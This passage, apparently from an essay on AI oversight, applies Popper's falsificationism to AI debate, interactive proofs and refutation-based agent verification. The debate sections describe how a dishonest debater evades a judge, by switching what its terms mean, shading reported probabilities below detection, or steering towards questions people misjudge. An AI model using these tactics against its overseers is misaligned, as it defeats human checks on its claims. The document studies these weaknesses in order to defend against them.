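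Popper also compares the acceptance of an observation to a jury's verdict. The jury answers a precise question of fact under rules meant to bring out the truth. Its verdict may still be false, and a higher court can overturn it. The judge in an AI debate makes the same sort of decision. "Is 1,000,000,000 plus 1,999,999,999 more than 2,147,483,647?" is a better question for that judge than "Was the defender's argument convincing?" because anyone can recheck the arithmetic.

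Miller adds that a test report can be useful even if no one has justified it. If the report contradicts theory A but not theory C, it implies that A is not preferable to C as far as truth is concerned. Someone who doubts the report can criticise it in turn.

A defender who loses an exchange may also try to repair the claim. After the crash, the defender of the binary search could say that the program was meant only for lists of up to a billion entries. The new claim is true, as far as anyone knows, but it covers less. Popper would accept a repair only if it makes the theory easier to test. His example of a repair that fails this standard is the FitzGerald–Lorentz contraction hypothesis, which reconciled an older theory with the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. He originally wrote that the hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. Adolf Grünbaum later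 showed that it did, and Popper conceded that it was testable, though less so than Einstein's theory of relativity. Since Popper misjudged this repair, a weak judge could make the same kind of mistake.

Lakatos had a similar rule, that a repair must add content, but he held a more radical view of refutation. As Buchholz and Raidl explain, he thought scientists should count a hypothesis as falsified only when they can replace it with one that has more content and fits the evidence. If he was right, a challenger who offers no rival cannot overturn a scientific theory, however many failed predictions they find. This limits one-sided challenge in open-ended research, where people may have good reason to keep using a flawed theory until they have a better one. It matters less for programs and proofs, which a counterexample can refute on its own.

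A harder problem is why anyone should act on a corroborated theory. The philosopher Wesley Salmon posed it as a dilemma at a conference in London in 1965: either science relies on induction after all, or it gives us no knowledge of the future. Popper describes corroboration as a record of past tests, but an engineer wants to know whether a bridge will stand next year. If past success is no reason to expect future success, the engineer seems to have no reason to prefer a theory that has passed every test to one that no one has tested.

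J. W. N. Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied that scientists can make rational predictions without induction. In a 1974 reply that *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes, Popper said that we may prefer conjectures that are highly informative and have so far stood up to criticism. Salmon granted that this would solve the problem if the preference were a rational basis for prediction. But claiming that it is, without giving a reason, assumes an answer to Salmon's question.

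Anyone who relies on an AI's answer faces the same problem. Someone who signs a contract because no challenger has found a fault in it assumes that challengers usually find the faults in bad contracts. Popper's theory does not support this assumption, but a developer can test it by giving challengers contracts with known faults.

### How much survival raises a probability

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the challenger. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true before anyone challenges it, *d* the chance that the challenger faults a false claim, and *f* the chance that it faults a true one. Then

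P(true | survived) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true, so *p* = 0.6. A challenger with *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1 faults 28 of the 40 false claims and 6 of the 60 true ones. That leaves 54 true claims and 12 false ones, so a surviving claim has a 54/66 probability of being true, or about 0.82. If *d* is only 0.1, the challenger faults 4 false claims and 6 true ones, leaving 54 true claims and 36 false ones. The probability that a surviving claim is true is then still 0.6, so the judge learns nothing from its survival.

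Survival is evidence for a claim only when the challenger objects to false claims more often than to true ones (*d* > *f*). If the challenger objects to true claims more often, survival is evidence against the claim. A challenger that objects to 90% of all claims, true or false, is as useless as one that never objects, so a high objection rate isn't enough to make survival informative.

Several challengers are better than one if they make their mistakes independently. With *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, a claim that survives two independent challenges has a 0.93 probability of being true, and one that survives three has a probability of 0.98. But copies of one model, or models trained on much the same data, are likely to miss the same faults. If a challenger misses 12 of the 40 false claims because it can't recognise the kind of fault they contain, every copy will miss the same 12. If each copy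 also objects to true claims at random 10% of the time, about 44 true claims survive three challenges, along with the 12 false ones. The probability that a surviving claim is true is then 0.78, which is lower than after a single challenge.

People can also share blind spots. Bloch's binary search had the same bug as Bentley's, so asking one of them to check the other's program might not have helped.

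Popper would ask where *p* comes from. He argues that the probability of any universal theory is close to zero in a large enough universe, because such a theory makes a claim about so many cases. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero however good the challenger is. This is a serious problem for laws of nature, but for AI answers *p* can be the share of questions a model gets right. A developer can measure this share on questions with known answers, and can also count how often the challenger faults right and wrong answers. These counts support hypotheses about frequencies, which Popper thought scientists could test like any others. But the frequencies may be quite different for questions that no one can answer yet, and they may change if the defender learns which faults the challenger misses.

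The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo does not use *p* in her account of testing. She says a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed that test had it been false. By this standard, a challenge with *d* = 0.7 is a fairly severe test, and one with *d* = 0.1 is hardly a test. Mayo shares Popper's interest in how hard people have tried to find an error, but she, unlike Popper, regards passing a severe test as good evidence for a claim, because the test was likely to expose any error.

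A Bayesian would object that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. If only 5 of the model's 100 claims are true, then 4.5 true claims and 28.5 false ones survive the better challenger on average, so a surviving claim has only a 0.14 probability of being true. Mayo answers such examples by arguing that the proportion of true claims in a larger group is not evidence about the particular claim tested. But a developer who has to accept or reject thousands of answers can't ignore that proportion, because it determines how many of the accepted answers will be wrong.

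Mayo's approach has an advantage over using a single value of *d*, because a test can be severe for one kind of error and useless for another. If Bentley's program skipped the last entry too often, running it on a thousand random lists would almost certainly expose the error, but the same test has no chance of exposing the addition that goes wrong on lists of over a billion entries. A judge who hears that a claim has survived criticism should therefore ask which errors the criticism could have found.

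### Two AI systems that look for refutations

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests scientific hypotheses. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2 production.

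One language model agent designs a test. It can see which data are available but not the values, so it can't choose a test to suit the results. Another model checks that the test is relevant, meaning that its outcome follows from the null hypothesis. A second agent then writes and runs the code, and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

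The system converts each p-value *p* into an e-value, *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It keeps a running product of the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 10. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1 given the earlier data, so the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The 10% limit holds even if later tests depend on earlier results, and no matter when the system stops.

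For ZAP70, a test for physical contact between proteins gave a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5, which corresponds to κ = 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produced no result. The fourth, on rare mutations, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, enough to reject the null hypothesis.

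Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on false hypotheses, which they made by shuffling the data, and on hypotheses that earlier research supported. They aimed for an error rate of 10%. On three sets of hypotheses, it wrongly accepted 8% to 10% of the false ones and correctly accepted 58% to 64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists did about as well on one of the sets but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

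The error rate depended heavily on the details of the design. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8% to 34%, because the system was refuting statements irrelevant to the question. When Huang and colleagues combined the p-values by Fisher's method, an older technique that assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point, the error rate was between 17% and 31%. When they replaced the main language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

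POPPER tries to support a scientist's idea by refuting the null hypothesis. Popper would not have accepted this use of refutation, because he wanted scientists to try to refute their own ideas. When POPPER fails to reject a null hypothesis, it has shown little. Suppose that half of all null hypotheses are true. On the interleukin-2 set, POPPER rejects false ones with probability *d* = 0.58 and true ones with probability *f* = 0.08. By the survival formula, a null hypothesis that survives has a 69% chance of being true, so the scientist's idea still has a 31% chance of being right.

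*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies refutation to an AI's own plans. Its system, BlackSwan, is for agents that carry out tasks in a user's apps, where a mistake can be hard to undo. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent could confirm the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, and still charge a guest who had cancelled by message, because it never looked for a reason not to make the payment.

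Before any action that changes something, BlackSwan makes the agent predict what the action will achieve. The agent then lists specific ways it could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code it is about to run. It must finish this list before it looks for evidence, which it does by reading messages or records without changing them. It must reach a verdict on every suspicion, and if it confirms even one, it has to draft a new action. It can go ahead despite a suspicion it cannot test beforehand.

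Oh and colleagues tested the system on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with the language model Qwen3.5-27B. On the 417 harder tasks, the agent completed 58.4% without any verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best result for any other method was 69.8%, from ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action is right. In a further experiment, with the model's extended reasoning turned off, they varied the question the agent asked and whether it had to write down its concerns before testing them. It completed these shares of the tasks:

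| What the agent asks | Concerns written down first | Concerns formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true for this action to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for refutations helped only when the agent had to commit to specific suspicions in advance. Oh and colleagues' explanation, citing Huang and colleagues, is that a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to pick ones that seem easy to resolve. Popper's demand for sincere attempts at refutation therefore seems to need enforcing, even when a model is checking its own work.

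Surviving BlackSwan's checks is still weak evidence that a task succeeded. At the last action, the agent raised a confirmed objection in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. Taking these as rough values of *d* and *f*, survival multiplies the odds of success by only 0.971/0.793, or about 1.2. This probably understates how much the checks achieve, because an agent that catches an error can correct it and turn a failure into a success. For ACCORD, the figures were 1.8% and 4.1%, so its approval of the last action was, if anything, slight evidence of failure.

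The most common mistake in these experiments was leaving out a change that the task required. BlackSwan reduced such omissions to 16.1 per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. Omissions are hard for either system to catch because both run checks only when the agent proposes an action, and the agent never proposes the missing change.

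## Cross-examination of a written-out argument

One-sided challenge has its strongest guarantee when the defender writes out every step of its argument in advance. The challenger then accepts the argument or names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved how little the judge has to read in such a debate.

### Checking one step

The argument is treated as a circuit, which is a calculation made of small steps called gates. Each gate takes two inputs and produces one output, all of them 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A large enough circuit can carry out any computation that a computer finishes in a fixed number of steps.

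Suppose a bank blocks a payment if the payee is new and the amount is over a limit, or if someone has flagged the account. Two logic gates can compute this. Gate 1 is an AND of "new payee" and "over the limit", and gate 2 is an OR of gate 1's output and "flagged". In this case the payee is new, the amount is over the limit and no one has flagged the account, so both gates should output 1 and the bank should block the payment.

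A dishonest defender that claims the final output is 0 has to write down a value for each gate. If it writes 0 for gate 1, the challenger names gate 1, because 0 doesn't follow from two inputs of 1. If it writes 1 for gate 1 and 0 for gate 2, the challenger names gate 2. If it writes 1 for both, it contradicts its own claim, and the challenger only has to point to the final value.

The same reasoning proves soundness for a circuit of any size. If the claim is false, the defender must write either a final value that contradicts it or at least one false value. The first false value, in the order the circuit computes its gates, is at a gate whose inputs are both right, so it can't follow from them. An honest challenger can find that gate by running the circuit and comparing the results, and the judge will then reject the claim.

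Completeness is easier to prove. If the claim is true, an honest defender writes the true value of every gate. Each value follows from that gate's inputs, so the defender wins whichever gate a dishonest challenger names.

When a gate fails the check, the judge knows only that at least one of the three written values is false, and it may be an input. Unlike Charmides, the defender of a circuit can't avoid rejection by taking a value back. Someone with a true claim never needs to write values that conflict, so the judge can reject the argument without working out which value is false.

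Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge reads, which they call debate query complexity, or DQC. For a function *f* that a circuit computes,

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(size) + 3

where the size is the number of gates. The logarithm is the number of bits in the gate number that the challenger gives. The other three bits are the values that the defender wrote for that gate and its two inputs. In a circuit with 1,024 gates, the gate number takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the judge reads 13 bits of the argument instead of 1,024 values. A challenger with no objection can name any gate, since the check will pass. Each doubling of the circuit adds only one bit, and a circuit with about a million gates takes 23.

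No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, using each one to decide where to look next, has fewer than 2*ᵏ* possible places to look in total. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. Choosing places at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

An input of a million bits takes at least about 20 readings, since log₂ of a million is about 20, and a more complex problem can take more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 is enough however complex the problem is. By their own formula, though, a circuit with a trillion gates, the square of the input's length, would take about 43, which is still very few.

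Bentley's proof for his binary search would have suited this kind of challenge, since checking its faulty step takes only one addition. But the soundness proof depends on a challenger who recomputes every step, which few textbook readers do, and on a judge who has the right rule for checking a step. A judge who thought computers could add numbers of any size would have accepted the faulty step.

### Halving the disputed stretch

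In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a bisection protocol for computations that are too long to write out in full. The defender states the result of the computation and the state of the program halfway through. The challenger says which half contains an error, the defender gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process on smaller and smaller segments.

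If the program starts in the right state and the defender's final state is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, whatever midpoint the defender gives. The same is true when a half that contains an error is split again. In a computation of 1,024 steps, ten midpoints narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge checks. The judge has to read each midpoint in full, so this works only if the program's state is small enough to read.

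Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting prime numbers. Suppose a defender claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate might go as follows:

| Disputed range | Defender's count | How the defender divides it | Half that the challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
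| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the one above and that 15 is 3 × 5, so the defender loses. The defender could have put the extra prime in a different place, but it couldn't leave it out, because the counts have to add up to 7.

To cover all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the debate would need about 300 halvings. The judge would still only have to add and subtract, and test one number at the end. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The judge gets an answer that no judge could have worked out alone, but only because the theory puts no limit on the debaters' computation.

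Circuits allow another way to narrow a dispute besides bisection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt a protocol from the Karchmer–Wigderson game, a standard tool for studying circuits. The two sides start at the final output and take turns choosing which input to trace back. The judge reads their choices and checks the one input bit they reach, which takes one reading for each level of the circuit, plus one for the input. If a circuit has a thousand levels and a million gates, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 when the challenger names a gate.

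### Saving time and settling harder questions

A challenger can help the judge settle questions the judge couldn't settle alone, but pointing to a step in a short argument only saves the judge time.

Complexity theorists usually count a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can this conference have a schedule without clashes?" is an example, because anyone who has found such a schedule can show it to the judge. If the answer is no, there may be no short proof.

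Suppose the defender presents a schedule and writes out a check of every requirement. A judge could go through all the checks in polynomial time without a challenger. If a challenger points to one check, the judge finishes sooner but can still settle only questions in NP this way.

The challenger can contribute more if it may reply with any short statement. An argument with 1,024 steps allows 1,024 challenges, and a judge could try them all. A reply of 1,000 binary digits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is far too many to try. Irving and colleagues show how the range of questions grows as the two sides alternate:

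| Statements in the debate | What the defender has to show | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the judge works out the answer | P (polynomial time) |
| One | Some statement convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | Some statement convinces the judge whatever the challenger replies | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of the question | The defender always has a reply that leads to a win | PSPACE |

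PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A written proof would need an answer to every move the opponent might make at every turn, so it would be exponentially long. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing a single game in front of the judge.

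The two sides also alternate in bisection, with the defender giving a midpoint and the challenger picking a half. Bisection can therefore settle disputes about a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in 100 rounds, although no one could write out all the steps for a challenger to inspect. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists expect it to be much larger.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues combines alternation with step-checking:

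PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

The right-hand side is the set of functions that a debate can decide while the judge reads at most a constant times log *n* bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, except that the judge may also consult notes of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of the same length.

To prove that debates can decide everything in PSPACE/poly with the judge reading so few bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary debate that a judge could assess in polynomial time. The defender writes out every step of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the challenger names a faulty step, so the judge doesn't have to assess the debate itself. If assessing the debate takes a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Applying the method again to the new, shorter check doesn't help, because each application adds three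 bits.

In the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most *a* log₂ *n* bits, for some constant *a*. Then there are only about *nᵃ* places where the judge might ever look. The debaters can skip any round that contains none of them, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The notes can be a polynomial-size table listing where the judge looks next after each possible reading. A polynomial-time judge can therefore handle the debate, so the function is in PSPACE/poly.

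The theorem suggests that people could oversee very complex work by reading very little of it. But it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the judge's rules as an exact circuit. Neither assumption holds in practice, and no one can write out a person's judgement as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theorem predicts.

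### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

A step in a written argument can have several meanings, unlike a logic gate, whose value can only be 0 or 1. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics puzzles that confused the judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that the dishonest debaters often got away with changing what they meant.

One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone. It stays the same for the ice and the air together, and that combined displacement would have to increase for the water to spill over. The debater could defend either step of the argument by choosing whichever meaning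 made that step correct. An honest opponent could try to explain the switch, but had only 250 characters for each argument, and the explanation didn't reliably work.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let the challenger question a copy of the defender taken just after the defender made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step the challenger will attack, so it can't choose its answer to protect that step. The challenger attacks the second step if the copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the first step if it says the ice and the air. If different copies give different answers, the challenger can quote them to the judge as a contradiction. The challenger may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read what the challenger quotes.

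This kind of cross-examination complements step-checking, since a challenger can't name a faulty step until the defender has settled what the steps are. One example again uses prime numbers. The defender claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4, by counting 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the defender has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime left is 7 and the second count is wrong. An earlier copy of the defender says that the range excludes 5, so the challenger disputes the second count. If the copy had said that the range includes 5, the challenger would have disputed the addition.

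Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can question an earlier copy of a language model simply by removing the later messages from the text the model sees. People are harder to copy, so Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, in which one member leaves the room and later answers the question from the other's notes. They had not tested this.

In theory, earlier copies of the defender also widen the range of questions that debate can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is like NP except that the proofs can be exponentially long. Bisection fails when a single state of the program is too large for the judge to read, because the defender can then describe each midpoint vaguely and fill in the details later. Copies that can't communicate have to give consistent answers about those details, so the defender has to commit to an exponentially long argument at the start. The judge reads only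 a few bits of it.

Barnes and colleagues were not sure that the method would work against a determined opponent. A defender might refuse to answer by claiming that the question is badly framed, though they thought the challenger could quote the refusal if the defender later relied on the point. They also worried about training. A debater needs its own copies to agree with one another but benefits if its opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict their answers. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates can't coordinate in secret, and they lose unless they make the same move. Such a game may have no stable outcome for training to reach.

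A reader of their report objected that even two copies of an honest debater might answer a question differently if it is obscure enough. If the protocol punished every inconsistency, it would lose its completeness, because a dishonest challenger could keep asking strange questions until an honest defender contradicted itself.

### Noisy human judgement

Doubly-efficient debate drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to rule out protocols in which an honest model could win only by searching through every possible answer. In their protocol, the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and it has the advantage even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest side nor the judge has to do much work.

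They also replace the judge's known rules with a human-judgement oracle, a source that answers small questions but whose inner workings the protocol can't use. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks real people. Using an oracle rules out many classic methods for checking a single powerful prover, because the theorems behind those methods are false when a computation can consult one. Chen and colleagues have since developed methods for questioning a single model that work with such an oracle.

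If people always gave the same answer to the same question, step-checking would carry over almost unchanged. The defender would write out a long procedure, including its predicted human judgements, and the challenger would name one step to check. The judge would need the same small number of human judgements for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one.

But people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each judgement as the answer of a person chosen at random, who says yes with some probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher supplies a plan, and one of its instructions is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, condenses each round of the debate into a few lines of code. It works like this:

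1. The defender reports a probability. For example, it says there is a 0.75 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. The challenger accepts the number or rejects it. A rejection ends the debate, and the judge is called in to check that number.
3. If the challenger accepts, the protocol draws a random number between 0 and 1. It records "yes, the study is flawed" if the number is at most 0.75, and "no" otherwise. The next round starts from that answer.

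In the original protocol, the two sides produce the random number together. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, then they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the defender chooses 0.83 and the challenger 0.46, the sum is 1.29 and the result is 0.29, so they record a yes. As long as at least one side chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other does. A dishonest defender therefore can't report honest probabilities and then rig the answers in its favour. To keep the choices separate, each side gets the other's number from an independent copy.

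When the challenger rejects a number, the judge puts the disputed question to many people. The defender wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 0.75, and loses otherwise. If the challenger accepts every number, the judge asks no one, and the answer recorded in the last round decides the result.

"Close enough" leaves room for a dishonest defender to shade every probability by slightly less than the judge can detect. Over thousands of steps, these small errors could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore applies only to procedures that are stable in a particular sense, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Let *M* be the procedure, and let *O* and *O*′ be two sources of human judgement that may differ slightly. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every *O*′ and every input,

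|P(*M* says yes using *O*) − P(*M* says yes using *O*′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any question)

The smaller *K* is, the less an error in the individual judgements can change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare averaging many people's answers with asking whether an odd number of them said yes. Suppose 1,000 people would all say no, and an error raises each one's chance of saying yes from 0 to 0.001. The expected share of yes answers rises by only 0.001, so *K* is about 1. The chance of an odd number of yes answers rises from 0 to about 0.43, so *K* is at least several hundred. They consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that a tiny error in one person's answer can reverse. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the challenger win by showing that the defender has divided a claim in a way that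 is too sensitive to small errors.

With this condition, the proof resembles the one for circuits. If a dishonest defender reports a probability far from the truth, the challenger will almost certainly reject it, and the judge's sample will almost certainly confirm the error. If all the reports are nearly right, the debate has the same result as running the procedure with slightly different people, and stability keeps the conclusion from changing much. An honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/5. By the usual calculation, a majority vote over about 130 repetitions would reduce each kind of error to around 1%.

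The table compares the resources required, leaving out constant factors. *T* is the number of steps in the procedure, *S* is the size of the program's state, and *l* is the length of a question to a person.

| Protocol | Honest side's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, with fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Naming one step, with fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
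| Reported probabilities, with noisy answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The number of human judgements a debate needs can be very large even if it doesn't grow with *T*. When *K* is 1, the judge in the published protocol checks the defender's number to within 1/600, which takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million human judgements. In a procedure of 1,000 steps, an honest defender would have to simulate about 50 million judgements for each step. A judge could instead carry out the whole procedure with real people, using at most one judgement per step. With these constants, the debate saves human effort only if the procedure has more than about 20 million steps.

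Better constants would lower the figure, but high precision requires a large sample in any case. An ordinary opinion poll needs about 350,000 people for a margin of error of 1/600. The number of judgements also rises with the square of *K*, so a procedure with a *K* of 10 needs 100 times as many as one with a *K* of 1.

There is little doubt about the theorem itself. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a code library from Google DeepMind, contains a proof of it checked by the program Lean. The proof uses different constants and a slightly more general stability condition. It covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each party asks the oracle, but not the memory they use.

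The theorem guarantees the answer that people would reach if they carried out the procedure themselves. In the caffeine example, the judge learns whether about three quarters of people see a flaw in the study, but those people could all be wrong. The slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since a debater could steer towards questions that people systematically get wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

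In another version of the protocol, the defender, rather than the researcher, writes the plan and justifies each part of it. The challenger can fault the justifications as well as the work. But the defender must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and some correct answers may have no such argument of a manageable length. The honest challenger must also predict human judgements accurately enough to recognise a faulty step.

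## Questioning a single AI without an opponent

Doubly-efficient debate fails if the challenger is dishonest or not good enough. A judge can sometimes do without one by asking random questions of a single defender it doesn't trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this arrangement, called an interactive proof, in 1985, and complexity theorists have studied it since.

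### Questions that only an honest defender can answer

A standard example uses graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, so a defender can prove that they are the same by giving the renaming. If the defender instead claims that two graphs with 20 points each are different, a judge checking by brute force would have to rule out about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ renamings.

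Instead, the judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, renames its points at random, and asks the defender which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough defender can always tell which. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so any defender can only guess. Similarly, someone who can't tell two wines apart can use a blind tasting to test a friend who says they can.

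A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1024. In the survival formula, ten rounds give *d* = 1023/1024 and *f* = 0. Even if only 1% of such claims were true, a claim that survived all ten rounds would have a 0.91 probability of being true. This value of *d* follows from the coin flips and holds for any defender that can't see them, whereas a developer has to estimate *d* for an AI challenger.

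### Random questions in place of an opponent

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle by questioning one untrusted defender with unlimited computing power. One defender is therefore enough to settle everything two debaters can settle in the 2018 proposal.

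This is surprising because an opponent knows where the error is. In the debate about primes up to 16, the challenger picked the false half every time and reached 15. A judge picking halves at random would have had a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the chance would be 1 in 2³⁰⁰.

Shamir's proof avoids this problem by translating the claim into polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. A lie about one case then changes the formula's value almost everywhere, so a random question is likely to expose it.

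Suppose the question is how many of the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1 make "*x* or *y*" true, where 1 means true. The answer is 3. The polynomial *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its four values gives the count. But it also has a value when *x* is 5, which means nothing in logic. A defender who claims that the count is 4 might fare as follows:

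1. The judge asks for a formula in *x* alone, which adds together the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The right one is *x* + 1, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The defender needs them to add up to 4, so it sends 2*x* + 1.
2. The judge sets *x* to a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 5. The defender's formula gives 11, so it must now defend 11 as the total for *x* = 5. The true total is 6.
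3. The judge asks for a formula in *y*, with *x* fixed at 5. The right one is 5 − 4*y*. The defender needs a total of 11, so it sends 5 + *y*.
4. The judge sets *y* to another random number, say 7, and works out 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. The defender's formula gives 12, so the defender loses.

The defender avoids being caught only if the judge picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the right one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 each time, or 2/101 overall. Picking from a larger range of numbers reduces the chance further. Shamir's proof extends the method to questions that alternate between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in a board game, with extra steps that stop the polynomials from becoming too complicated.

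### Questions that a person can't answer

A judge may not need to question an argument if every step can be written formally. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI wrote its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, entirely in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

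Much of what people want from AI depends on human judgement, which no one can write in Lean. Shamir's method also fails here, because its last step needs a formula into which the judge can substitute numbers, such as 5 for *x* and 7 for *y*. In the caffeine review, one step depends on whether a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. People can answer yes or no about any real study, but no study corresponds to the number 5, so the human-judgement oracle has no answer for it.

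Complexity theorists say that a result relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle PSPACE, and their result relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a new example, an oracle constructed by Adam Bouland and colleagues with which a judge questioning one defender cannot settle some problems that a quantum computer can solve quickly. Without an oracle, the judge could settle all such problems. Combined with other recent work, their result also gives the first oracle for which questioning two defenders settles more than questioning one. Fortnow had asked in a doctoral thesis whether such an oracle exists.

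These oracles are mathematical constructions, and human judgement may be easier to work with. But Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose an AI claims that people would approve all 1,000 passages of a contract, when they would reject one. If the judge has people read 20 passages chosen at random, they have a 2% chance of seeing the one they would reject, whereas an honest challenger would point to it.

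### Procedures that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the obstacle in two settings. In one, the procedure is robust, meaning its conclusion stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

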